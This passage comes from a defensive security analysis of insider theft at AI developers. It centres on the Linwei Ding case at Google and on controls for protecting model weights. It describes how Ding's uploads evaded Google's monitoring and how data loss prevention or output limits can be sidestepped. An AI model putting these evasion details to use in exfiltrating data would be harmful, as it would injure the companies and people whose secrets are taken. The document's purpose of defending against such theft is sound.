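The models from Reidy, G-Research, and Nurse and colleagues all begin with an event that turns an employee against the organisation. A sceptic can object that nobody can identify that event until after the theft. Thousands of people miss promotions, and investigators call a missed promotion a "tipping point" only when they look back at the person who stole.

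The evidence largely supports the sceptic. Nurse and colleagues found a catalyst in 87% of their cases, but they counted catalysts they could easily infer as well as stated ones, and anyone who knows how a case ended can usually find something that looks like a cause. By contrast, only 8% of the cases recorded any observed behaviour on computers that might have served as a warning. Even a rumour can be a catalyst. In one CERT case they cite, a systems administrator started building a logic bomb because of rumours that bonuses would be lower.

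The FBI's system for predicting which employees would become insider threats failed. *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program* (Schneier, 2013) reproduces a press account in which the system did statistically worse than chance. It was probably no better than guessing, because if it had been reliably worse, the FBI could have reversed its predictions and used them. Reidy concluded that predicting such rare events may be impossible and that organisations should start with deterrence.

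According to Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013), he still considered personnel records, such as those showing who faces discipline or dismissal and whose work is getting worse, much more valuable than monitoring software. This is consistent with his doubts about prediction, because an employer can see a dismissal or demotion when it happens, even if nobody can tell whether it will lead to theft.

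Suppose 400 of a company's 5,000 employees miss a promotion, face discipline or hand in their notice in a given year. If two people steal that year and both are among the 400, the other 398 are innocent. Treating all 400 as suspects would be unfair and might create some of the grievances the company fears. But without guessing who has become a threat, the company can remove old permissions whenever anyone changes roles and check recent downloads whenever anyone with access to sensitive files resigns.

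Private troubles are a less promising basis for controls. SC Magazine's *RSA 2013 user habits and behavior can denote a future insider thief* (2013) reports that Reidy and his FBI colleague Kate Randal, at an earlier conference, recommended watching for divorce, stress and financial hardship. But Vigilance Security Magazine's *Thoughts on the FBI's Preso at Black Hat* argues that following each employee's finances and friendships is close to impossible for an employer. The researcher's employer might likewise not learn of her job offer until she resigned, a day after she had moved the file to the USB drive.

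## What have insiders taken from AI and chip companies, and how?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files in 2022 and 2023. During that time he negotiated with a start-up in China and then worked for it without Google's knowledge. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A judge later threw out half of the convictions, but the trial produced an unusually full public account of how an insider took secrets from an AI company. Google designs its own AI chips, so the case also shows what a thief might want from a chip maker.

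### What Ding was allowed to see

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. He helped to make graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the computing for AI, run efficiently. The job gave him permission to read confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models that ran on them.

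The two sides disagreed about how many other people had the same access. According to the indictment, Google limited the secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labelled its confidential material incoherently (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). This mattered because information legally counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. The jury sided with the prosecution, but a company can meet that legal test and still let far more people read a document than need to.

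### How he copied the files

The Wire China's report on the trial traces Ding's interest in leaving to August 2020, when he began talking to a recruiter in China. The recruiter introduced him to six companies, but none of the introductions worked out. In May 2022 he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. He made his first upload on 21 May, and Rongshu formally offered him the job in June, at about $14,800 a month. He had been looking for other work for well over a year before the first upload, and Google had no obvious way to see those conversations.

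He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He had kept work and personal notes in the same application since he joined, so a colleague looking at his screen would probably have seen nothing odd.

Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within three months, and continued until 2 May 2023. This resembles the typical exfiltration case in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's knowledge base, except that Ding spread his uploads over almost a year. An alarm set to trigger at 500 files would not have gone off on the first day.

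Published totals differ because they count different things and because the investigation grew. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) mentions more than 500 files, and the 2025 version more than 1,000. By the trial, prosecutors described over 1,200 documents with more than 14,000 pages, and claimed that 105 of those documents were trade secrets.

The secrets covered Google's Tensor Processing Units (its own AI chips), the machines that hold them, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one computer.

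### Two uploads, two outcomes

Google required two-factor authentication, logged employees' file transfers and ran a data loss prevention system, which watches for sensitive files leaving the network. None of these measures exposed Ding's earlier uploads in 2022 and 2023, but Google noticed within days when Ding uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023.

| | Uploads from May 2022 to May 2023 | Upload of 2 December 2023 |
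|---|---|---|
| Material | More than 1,000 files, including the trade secrets | 66 files, some with information about Google's staff |
| Access Ding already held | Work laptop, account, and permission to read confidential documents | The same |
| Outsider stages that were absent | Weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control | The same |
| Nearest ATT&CK techniques | Valid accounts, data from information repositories, screen capture, data staging, exfiltration to cloud storage | Valid accounts, exfiltration to cloud storage |
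| What exposed it | A tip from outside the company | Google's own monitoring |
| Time from first act to discovery | About 19 months | Six days at most |

Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, explained at the trial why the monitoring had missed the first uploads. The software relied partly on information attached to a document, such as its author or the internal folder it came from, and Ding's copying had removed that information. The volume of activity also made the uploads harder to spot. Google's tool for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, which would come to about two billion during the months in which Ding was uploading, or well over a million for each document he took.

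The December files attracted attention because some contained details about employees, which made Google suspect that Ding was planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. This is a reason to look for particular kinds of content as well as large transfers. But this is only one comparison, and the two sets of uploads differed in other ways, including the account he used and the country he was in.

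### The inquiry that stopped too early

On 8 December a Google investigator questioned Ding by video. Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the confidential material he held, and the investigator closed the case.

Google had evidence contradicting Ding in its record of his network activity. Its staff searched that record three weeks later and found the uploads going back to May 2022. If the investigator had searched it on 8 December, Google would probably have uncovered the larger theft that day. Questioning an employee and asking for a signature lets a careless person correct a mistake, but a deliberate thief will sign anyway. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer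 less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing.

Another clue was that somebody had been scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his office in California, although he was in Beijing during the call. Google's cameras later showed a colleague doing it on 4, 6 and 8 December. Google had an alert for when an account connects from one place while its owner's badge opens a door in another, but the company failed to flag the discrepancy. The alert is close to one of MITRE's analytics for valid accounts.

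The colleague, an intern, told the court that Ding hadn't mentioned raising money for a company. She also said that staff often scanned each other's badges after Google began requiring them to come to the office. If so, the badge records were already unreliable, because honest employees were creating the same false entries as a thief would. The intern doesn't appear to have known about the theft, so her part in it also suggests that two-person authorisation can fail when the second person unknowingly helps an insider as a favour.

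### A tip from outside

Ding had left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He gave himself away on 24 November, when he presented it to investors at a Beijing event held by MiraclePlus, a programme that funds start-ups. In his slides, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms on this scale, and he named Google's platform as one to copy and upgrade.

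At the end of December, two days after Ding had resigned, someone who hasn't been publicly identified told Google about the presentation. Google suspended his network access within an hour but left his laptop working overnight. The next morning he used it to delete thousands of the PDF files he had made, and Google didn't lock the machine until half an hour later. The deletion achieved little, since Google still had its logs and the FBI later found more than 1,000 of the files in his personal account. An employer with less complete records might have lost its evidence in that half hour. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

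The main theft doesn't fit CERT's pattern of theft close to resignation, because those uploads ended almost eight months before Ding resigned. Only the December upload came near that date, 24 days before it. Checking everything he had uploaded in the two years before he resigned would have found both, while checking only the last month would have found just the 66 files from December.

### The verdict and what remains of it

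Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised that number to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The jury found him guilty of all 14 counts after about three hours.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts and let the seven trade-secret convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The timing of Ding's plans was central to the ruling. The evidence about his later intentions came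 from the last months of 2023, after he had taken the secrets, when he was applying to a government-sponsored talent programme and seeking state-owned customers.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500.

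The Justice Department is appealing against Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts, according to ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing against his conviction. For now, a court has found that he stole trade secrets, but prosecutors have failed to prove that he acted for the Chinese government. In CERT's terms, this is theft of intellectual property by someone who wanted a better job and then his own company.

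The punishment came more than four years after the first upload. In October 2026 the US State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three affiliates. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, though the indictment describes a signed agreement to exchange capital for a 7% share. Penalties like these may deter other people and investors, but they come too late to stop anyone from using the stolen secrets.

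### What the documents were worth

It is unclear whether Ding's documents helped anyone. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone else, but they argued that the documents would have let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. Steve Novak, a defence expert, thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

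Both could be partly right. A specification can save an experienced engineer months of mistakes, but the engineer still has to buy the chips, write the software and make the whole system work. One investment firm seems to have seen this difficulty, and it declined to fund Ding's project with Rongshu because it wanted more detail on how he would carry it out.

Some of what Ding offered was knowledge he carried in his head. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the company's staff about one of Google's internal software libraries. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge wasn't once a person had left the job. He still worked for Google at the time. A year later he sent MiraclePlus a link to a video of a product demonstration, and prosecutors alleged that it showed him explaining technology Google had built. Blocking uploads would do little to stop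 an engineer from explaining a design from memory.

Stolen model weights would be different, because the buyer could run the model without understanding how its developer had trained it. The thief wouldn't need to be an expert or join the buyer's company. Weights are also much harder to move. Even if each page took up a megabyte, Ding's 14,000 pages would come to 14 gigabytes, less than 1% of a two-terabyte model.

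### Has anyone stolen the weights of a leading model?

Ding's job let him read confidential information about Google's AI models, but the secrets in his case concern the computers that train and run them, so the case is not a precedent for the theft of model weights. An FBI official called the January verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, so no American court had previously convicted anyone of economic espionage for taking a model. This conclusion does not cover ordinary trade-secret cases, disputes that companies settled privately, or thefts that nobody noticed.

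Even if there were no public cases, that would be only mildly reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies had each held valuable weights for five years, or 50 company-years in total. If every theft became public and there had been none, each company's yearly risk could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. If only a third of thefts became public, it could be as high as 17%. Neither risk is negligible for a developer that would lose a billion dollars from one theft.

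Without cases, developers would also have no record of how people steal weights. They would have to work out the likely routes from what each job allows someone to do, and use document thefts mainly to learn about the people involved and their employers' mistakes.

### How far the cases can support a general claim

A case from outside the AI industry involved a similar number of files. Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a Southern California company, pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets after transferring more than 3,600 files. The US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence, almost four times as long as Ding's. The files concerned military technology, such as the detection of missile launches. The case shows that an engineer can remove several thousand technical files from an employer that does national security work.

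Civil lawsuits provide more examples, but the evidence is weaker. In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly taking its trade secrets. The complaint gives only xAI's side, and a company suing over trade secrets has good reason to describe the alleged theft as deliberate and the material as valuable. Many such suits settle, which may leave the facts unresolved.

Even if Ding's theft were a random choice from all thefts at AI companies, a single case would leave a wide range for the true share of thefts that come to light through an outside tip, from about 3% to 100% at 95% confidence. Five randomly chosen cases that all came to light this way would narrow the range only to between 48% and 100%.

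Cases that reach court are also a biased sample. Google found the main theft because Ding advertised his connection with the company to a room of investors, and a more discreet engineer might not have been caught. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", although at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. If the first description is fair, Google failed for 19 months to notice a thief who wasn't especially skilled, despite its extensive monitoring.

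One well-documented case is more useful for testing a particular defence than for estimating how often thefts occur. Google's logs held the evidence against Ding from the first day, and its staff found it quickly once they had a reason to search his history. A company can check for the same weakness by asking a trusted employee to copy harmless marked documents by a similar route and seeing whether anyone notices.

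## How are controls derived when the attacker starts with access to the weights?

Security teams usually derive controls by breaking an attack into techniques and looking up what prevents each one. For insider theft, they could start with the typical exfiltration case in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's knowledge base, which ends with the insider copying files to a USB drive. This method yields a few good controls against that theft, but very few that would stop an engineer whose job includes copying model weights.

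### Looking up the typical theft

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes a table that pairs each technique in its knowledge base with mitigations from ATT&CK. The version below includes the entries for the four steps of the typical case and adds a judgement of how much the mitigations would hinder an engineer who has permission to read the weights.

| Step | Technique | Mitigations in the Center's table | Effect on the engineer |
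|---|---|---|---|
| Download from a repository | T1213 | User training (M1017), user account management (M1018), audit (M1047) | None, if the job requires the access |
| Gather the files in one place | T1074 | None | None |
| Pack them into an archive | T1560 | Audit (M1047) | Slight |
| Copy them to a removable drive | T1052 | Data loss prevention (M1057), limits on hardware (M1034), disabling a feature (M1042) | Strong, but only for removable drives |

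Account management limits people to the permissions they need, and audit here means reviewing those permissions periodically. Both can remove access from someone who has no reason to read the weights, but not from an engineer who needs them to fine-tune the model. The training is mostly policy. MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* (2018) recommends rules about what staff may store in a repository, which could keep weights out of general file shares but wouldn't deter a thief.

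MITRE now lists seven mitigations for this technique, four more than the Center's table. Encrypting stored data does little here because the system decrypts the files for any authorised engineer, and a second authentication factor does little because the engineer has it. A separate channel for incident communications helps only once someone has noticed the theft. The most useful addition is automatic deletion of data that nobody needs, since AI developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training and each one is another copy to protect.

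The entry for staging is blank because, according to MITRE's *Data Staged* (2017), the technique "cannot be easily mitigated with preventive controls" since it abuses ordinary system features, such as the ability to make a folder. This is slightly too pessimistic for cloud storage, where a company can decide who may write to which folder. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1074.002 Remote Data Staging* pairs remote staging with authorisation mechanisms, a control from a cloud security standard.

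For archiving, MITRE uses "audit" to mean scanning computers for unauthorised archiving programs. An engineer can use a permitted program, or skip the step.

The strongest controls come at the end of the sequence. A company that disables USB storage blocks copying to a USB drive, whatever the file contains. Data loss prevention is easier to get around because it has to recognise the file. MITRE's *Data Loss Prevention* describes it as detecting unencrypted sensitive data, so a thief who encrypts the file first may get past it.

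Many of the other entries in the Center's table assume an outsider. For valid accounts, the mitigations include password policies and limits on login attempts, which don't stop an account's owner from misusing it. In seven of the 76 rows, the only entry is "pre-compromise" (M1056), MITRE's label for measures that apply before an attacker gains access, which current employees already have. Another ten rows are blank, including those for copying from a shared network drive (T1039), an obvious way to take weights, and capturing the screen (T1113), which Ding did at Google.

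The Center for Threat-Informed Defense acknowledges that ATT&CK's mitigations were validated against external attackers, and it assumed that most would also help against insiders. That assumption is sound for mitigations involving USB drives but poor for those involving passwords. A company could still conclude that it had covered this theft, because three of the four steps have at least one mitigation. The Center's *Blog Posts* describe a similar problem in a case study of Windows security, where high coverage of ATT&CK techniques hid gaps in the defences.

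### Does ATT&CK include two-person authorisation?

Two-person authorisation is an obvious way to restrain an engineer who needs access, but neither it nor separation of duties is among ATT&CK's 44 mitigations. An older copy of MITRE's *Enterprise Mitigations* lists 42. Adding data loss prevention and the incident channel, which MITRE introduced in *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024), gives 44, the same number as in the current version.

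The details of one MITRE mitigation, *User Account Management*, suggest "requiring manual approval for temporary elevation of privileges" in cloud systems and recommend procedures for approving payments to prevent financial theft. An engineer with permanent permission to copy the weights doesn't need elevated privileges, so the first suggestion wouldn't apply. A developer could make it apply by replacing the permanent permission with access granted for an hour at a time, with a second person's approval each time.

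MITRE may have left out two-person authorisation because it is a way of organising work, whereas most ATT&CK mitigations are technical settings and tools. MITRE is unlikely to have left it out for being useless against outsiders, since an outsider who has stolen one account would also need a second person's approval.

In CERT's guide, Gardner and colleagues recommend the two-person rule as one form of separation of duties, which means dividing a process so that nobody can complete it alone. In software development, for example, one person writes a change, another reviews it and a third tests it. They match this advice to two entries in the US government's standard catalog of security controls, AC-5 (separation of duties) and AC-6 (least privilege). A defender who consults only ATT&CK could easily miss both controls.

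### Starting from the files

A more promising way to derive controls against this attacker is to start with the weights. There are many ways to take a file out of a company, and blocking one leaves the others, but the company has a limited number of copies of its best model and decides who can reach them. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights "the critical leverage point" because they embody a developer's investment in data, algorithms and computing.

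1. List every copy of the weights.
2. List the roles that can reach each copy, and whether each can read it, copy it, move it or give someone else access.
3. Remove every access path that no task needs.
4. Require a second person for the remaining actions that could take weights out of the protected systems.
5. Limit how much data can leave in a given time.
6. Keep the logs out of reach of the people whose actions they record.
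7. Check access again whenever someone joins, changes role or leaves.

Removing a path comes before adding approvals because it is a single change, while every approval takes someone's time. Most of these measures also appear in CERT's practices and, like those practices, are supported mostly by reasoning and hindsight.

### Finding the copies and the people

Suppose a developer has a model whose weights take up one terabyte, and 50 people can each copy them without anyone else's help. (The company and its figures are invented.)

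Besides the official copy, which is easy to find, there are copies of the weights on the servers that handle customer requests, in backups, among old versions from training, on machines once used for a test, and on discarded drives. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary of RAND's work on weight theft, includes the disposal of electronic waste among the ways to reach weights physically.

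Some copies of the weights may be on another company's premises. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. A developer that shares weights this way has to include the partner's staff in its list. Gardner and colleagues warn that a cloud provider's employees can typically reset passwords, copy disks and alter the hardware. The developer can encrypt its stored files with keys that the provider doesn't hold, but a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The developer therefore also needs a contract that covers who may touch those machines.

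Permission to read the weights file is only one kind of access path. An administrator who can't open the file may be able to take a snapshot of the whole disk, which is why MITRE recommends restricting who can create snapshots and manage backups. Whoever controls an automated program can also use any permissions it holds. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points to the fast-growing number of AI agents working inside companies. An engineer who can instruct an agent that reads the weights has an access path through that agent.

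The table shows who the 50 people are and how the developer could change their access.

| Role | People | What the work requires | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who fine-tune the model | 28 | Training runs that read the weights and save new versions | Researchers submit jobs, and a service runs them inside the protected cluster |
| Engineers who put the model on servers | 8 | Copying approved versions to new machines | Access remains |
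| Storage and cluster administrators | 8 | Repairing machines and managing space | They handle encrypted files without the keys, and can't log in to a machine while it has weights in memory |
| Security staff who manage keys and permissions | 2 | Changing who can decrypt the files | Access remains |
| Data-centre technicians | 4 | Replacing faulty drives | Every drive is encrypted, and old drives are destroyed on site |

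After these changes, only ten people can still copy usable weights without an accomplice. The researchers' path needs the most care because their code still reads the weights, so a dishonest researcher could write a job that hides pieces of them in its results. The service prevents this only if it also controls what leaves the cluster.

Companies sometimes give people access just because they have the skills to use it. In one of CERT's cases, a financial firm let a trader see the source code of its trading system because he had a degree in computer science. He built a backdoor that hid nearly $700 million in losses over several years. He didn't need that access to trade, so the firm could have removed it without slowing him down.

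To estimate the effect of the change, suppose each person independently has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year, though nobody knows the true figure. The chance that at least one of the 50 turns malicious that year is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. With ten people, it is 1.0%.

### Adding a second person

Two-person authorisation can protect the access that remains. An engineer who wants to move the weights asks to copy a particular version to a particular machine and gives a reason. A colleague approves or refuses. If the colleague approves, a transfer service makes the copy. The engineer never handles the file, because an engineer who received it could send it somewhere else.

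The software has to enforce separation of duties. Gardner and colleagues observe that staff can easily get around it if it exists only as a policy.

If all 50 people kept their access but needed a partner, a theft would require at least two malicious people. The chance of that in a year is 1 − 0.999^50 − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49, or about 0.12%, roughly a fortieth of the risk from a lone thief. This estimate seems slightly too high, since two malicious colleagues might never find out about each other.

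But the calculation assumes that each person turns malicious independently, and a thief who needs a partner will try to recruit one. Suppose the thief approaches colleagues one at a time, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing, a 40% chance of reporting the approach and a 50% chance of refusing but keeping quiet. The thief continues until someone agrees or reports the approach, so the chance of finding a partner before being reported is 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. The yearly risk is then about 20% of 4.9%, or 1.0%, which is eight times the risk calculated assuming independence.

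| Who can copy the weights | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Any of 50 people, alone | 4.9% |
| Any of 10 people, alone | 1.0% |
| Any two of 50, if malice is independent | 0.12% |
| Any two of 50, if one thief in five recruits a partner | 1.0% |
| Any two of 10, if one thief in five recruits a partner | 0.2% |

Honest staff's willingness to report an approach is therefore part of the control. If 70% of colleagues reported it instead of 40%, the thief's chance of finding a partner would fall from 20% to 12.5%. A company can encourage reporting by telling staff whom to contact and by treating them fairly when what they report proves innocent.

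Recruitment may be easier than these figures suggest. About half of the thieves in CERT's 24 cases of theft for business advantage worked with at least one other insider. If half of all would-be thieves could find a partner, two-person authorisation would only halve the risk. But those thieves weren't necessarily looking for someone to approve a transfer.

Groups of insiders can also operate for a long time. In another CERT case, a clerk at a department of motor vehicles and three accomplices spent more than five years issuing fraudulent driving licences, over 1,000 in total. One insider took the applicants' money in the car park, and another processed the applicants inside.

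An approver may also let a thief through out of carelessness or as a favour, like the colleague who scanned Ding's badge. If approvers accept half of all malicious requests without reading them, the thief doesn't need an accomplice, and the risk from 50 people is about 2.4%.

Having software pick the approver at random from other teams helps with both problems. If it picks from ten people, a thief with one accomplice among them has a 10% chance of getting that person. People on other teams are also less likely than teammates to owe the thief a favour. But approvers need to know enough about the work to recognise a strange request, which limits the teams they can come from.

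### Limiting how much can leave

An output limit caps how much data can leave the protected systems in a given time. It suits model weights because the files are large. The table compares several ways of removing the invented developer's one terabyte.

| Route | Time needed |
|---|---|
| A portable drive that writes 500 megabytes a second | 33 minutes |
| A network connection of 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
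| A network with a limit of 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days |
| The same limit, after shrinking the weights to a quarter of their size | 250 days |

If the transfer took 1,000 days, the company would have many chances to notice it, and the model would probably be out of date before the transfer finished. The last row covers a thief who stores each number less precisely, which makes the files smaller and the model somewhat worse.

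The limit isn't enough on its own because a portable drive, as in the first row, bypasses the network. The company also has to disable the ports on any machine that can read the weights and keep people from carrying out the machine's own drives. The hardware limits from the Center's table fit into the procedure here.

The limit should also apply to the whole cluster. If each researcher had a separate allowance of one gigabyte a day, a thief who controlled ten accounts could finish in 100 days.

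Such a low limit is practical only where little data needs to leave. Researchers can keep large results inside the cluster and take out only charts and summaries. The servers that answer customers are harder to limit. If they send 100 million two-kilobyte answers a day, their normal daily output is 200 gigabytes, and an insider who hid pieces of the weights in a tenth of it would need 50 days to get them all out. The developer can reduce this risk by letting those servers send data only through the program that delivers answers, and by requiring two people for any change to that program.

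Sometimes the company has to move a whole model, for example to a new data centre. That requires an exception to the limit, which a thief would also want. The transfer should therefore need a second person's approval, even if the engineer moves weights every week.

Output limits protect smaller secrets much less. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that someone can convey a valuable training method in a few lines of code or a short conversation. Ding's main uploads averaged only about 40 megabytes a day, even assuming a megabyte per page, which is far below the invented developer's limit. RAND recommends compartmentalising such secrets, which means dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The weights are easier to protect in this respect because a company can keep them together on secured servers.

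### Administrators who control the controls

An administrator who can't copy the weights may still be able to change the rule that prevents copying. According to Gardner and colleagues, privileged users can often log in as other people and falsify audit logs, and they typically approve changes to the systems they run. One administrator could raise the output limit for an hour, add a second account to the list of approvers, or install a version of the transfer service that skips the approval.

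The developer therefore has to protect the controls as it protects the weights. Two people should have to approve any change to permissions, encryption keys, output limits or the list of approvers. The same applies to changes to the code of the services that enforce these rules, and to the system that installs that code. Gardner and colleagues recommend that several privileged users design and operate such measures together, so that no single user can build in a way to bypass them.

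Every system that checks administrators needs an administrator of its own, but in practice the company can stop adding checks when the remaining powers belong to different teams. If the storage team can reach the encrypted files and the security team controls the keys, a thief needs someone from each team. The division fails if one manager can order both teams to act, or if one person fills in for a colleague on the other team.

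Logs need the same separation, and this is one part of the Center's table that applies to insiders almost unchanged. For deleting evidence (T1070), the table lists encryption, restricted file permissions and remote storage. MITRE explains remote storage as keeping logs where the company can better control access to them. The administrators of the weights should not be able to delete entries there. A small company with only one administrator can still send the logs to a manager or an outside auditor, as Gardner and colleagues suggest.

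How long the company keeps the logs also matters. Google discovered Ding's main theft about 19 months after his first upload, so a company that erased its records after a year would have lost the earliest ones. Logs preserve evidence and may deter people, but they don't prevent copying. Recognising a theft in the logs while it is happening is a separate problem.

### Emergency access

If a system requires two-person authorisation and a server breaks at three in the morning while the only approver is asleep, customers may lose the service until the approver wakes up. Companies often keep an emergency account that bypasses the normal rules, but a thief can use that account too, and can sometimes cause an emergency in order to use it.

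Having more possible approvers solves much of this. If each person is unreachable 10% of the time, a company that needs two particular people to agree can't get approval 19% of the time, compared with about 0.05% if any two out of five will do. The drawback is that five people form ten possible pairs instead of one, so the group is more likely to include two dishonest people. At the same 0.1% chance of malice, and before any recruitment, that risk is still only about 0.001% a year.

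Most emergencies don't require anyone to take the weights out of the cluster. An engineer can restart a machine, go back to an earlier version or send customers to another server while the output limit stays in force. The emergency account can therefore allow only those actions. It should expire after a few hours and alert several people as soon as someone uses it, and a person from another team should review its use the next day.

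### Joining, changing roles and leaving

New employees can start without access to the weights and get it only when a task requires it. This helps against a planted insider, whom a background check may miss, because the person has to wait for a suitable task and make a request that someone else sees. It doesn't help once the insider has a task that genuinely requires access.

Changes of role are easier to overlook. Gardner and colleagues find that organisations tend to give people access for a new job without removing their access for the old one. If ten people a year leave the hypothetical developer's group of 50 for other work and keep their access, while ten successors receive it, the group with access grows to 80 in three years. The chance of at least one thief rises from 4.9% to 7.7%, though the work hasn't changed. Permissions that expire automatically avoid this, because someone has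 to request and justify each renewal.

When someone leaves, the company has to end all of that person's access, including through accounts that aren't in their name. In one CERT case, an employer fired a software developer for poor performance but didn't change the password of a shared account. He used it to get into 24 colleagues' accounts and exploited 13 systems holding trade secrets worth about $1.3 million. If the employer had kept a list of shared accounts and who knew each password, it would have known which passwords to change.

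MITRE suggests disabling accounts after a period without activity, such as 30 days. That is reasonable for forgotten accounts but works poorly for a departing engineer, who might use the account every day until the company closes it. Disabling the engineer's accounts, drive access, badge and laptop together at a fixed time is better, and would avoid gaps like Google's delay in locking Ding's laptop.

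This works only if several departments act at once. The Interagency Security Committee's *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024), a US government guide, tells security staff to write their exit policy with personnel officers, managers and lawyers, and to adapt it to each case. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added material on access control and difficult departures to its own guide in September 2026.

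### The cost to research

These controls can slow research considerably if the developer puts them in the wrong place. Suppose its 28 researchers each start five jobs a day that read the weights, and a second person must approve every job. At three minutes each, the 140 approvals take seven hours of staff time a day. If each request waits 20 minutes, every researcher has a job on hold for an hour and forty minutes a day. The approvers would also soon stop reading the requests, so the rule would still slow research but provide little protection.

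The developer could instead let jobs run freely inside the cluster and require approval only for moving weights out of it. Approving five transfers a week would take 15 minutes in total. Researchers could no longer work on the files on their own machines, and some would need new tools to examine the model remotely. Building the job service would also take engineers away from other work.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that smaller companies may not have enough staff to divide duties, and that extra administrators are difficult to justify. They also advise employers to ensure that privileged users feel trusted. Applying the rules to everyone, including founders and senior researchers, probably helps keep a request for approval from looking like an accusation.

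### Which outsider controls still help

Mail filters and malware scanners don't stop an engineer from using an ordinary permission. Some other controls against outsiders, such as disabled USB ports, encrypted drives and filters on outgoing traffic, remain useful because they act on the data. Separating the cluster from the rest of the company's network also helps, because it leaves fewer routes out to monitor.

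Other controls against outsiders become useful again once the company has removed someone's access. A researcher who can no longer read the files may try a colleague's password, a software flaw or a forgotten server. Physical security keys, prompt patches and checks for unusual logins can then stop the researcher much as they would an intruder. In the simple model with a 30% chance of stopping each stage, the insider's chance of success falls from 70% to 34% if they must steal a colleague's credentials and get past the approval system before copying the files.

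## Can monitoring pick out an insider whose every action is permitted?

After the changes to access, ten people at the hypothetical developer can still copy usable weights as part of their jobs. If one of them decides to steal the weights, the theft skips the early stages at which the company could have blocked an outsider. Unless a second person has to approve each copy, the company depends on noticing that a permitted copy was made for the wrong purpose.

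A single permitted action is weak evidence of purpose. By Bayes' rule, seeing someone take an action multiplies the odds that they are a thief by the ratio of how often thieves take it to how often honest staff do. Suppose a thief always reads the weights on the day of the theft, and an honest engineer reads them on 80% of working days. Seeing an engineer read them multiplies the odds by 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1 to 800. If half of thieves connect an unapproved drive that day and one honest engineer in 1,000 does, seeing an engineer connect one multiplies the odds by 500.

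### How many alarms are right?

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom steal from it in a given year. A detector checks everyone once, catches 90% of the thieves and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average it flags 4.5 thieves and 50 honest people, so about one flagged person in twelve is a thief. Catching every thief would raise this only to about one in eleven, because nearly all the people flagged are honest.

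Monitoring software usually runs every day. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each working day, it produces about 12,500 false alarms in a year of 250 working days. In the table, the software is assumed to still catch 4.5 thieves a year and flag each once.

| | Checked once, 1% false alarms | Checked daily, 1% false alarms | Checked daily, 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags in a year | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
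| False flags in a year | 50 | 12,500 | 125 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1 in 12 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 29 |

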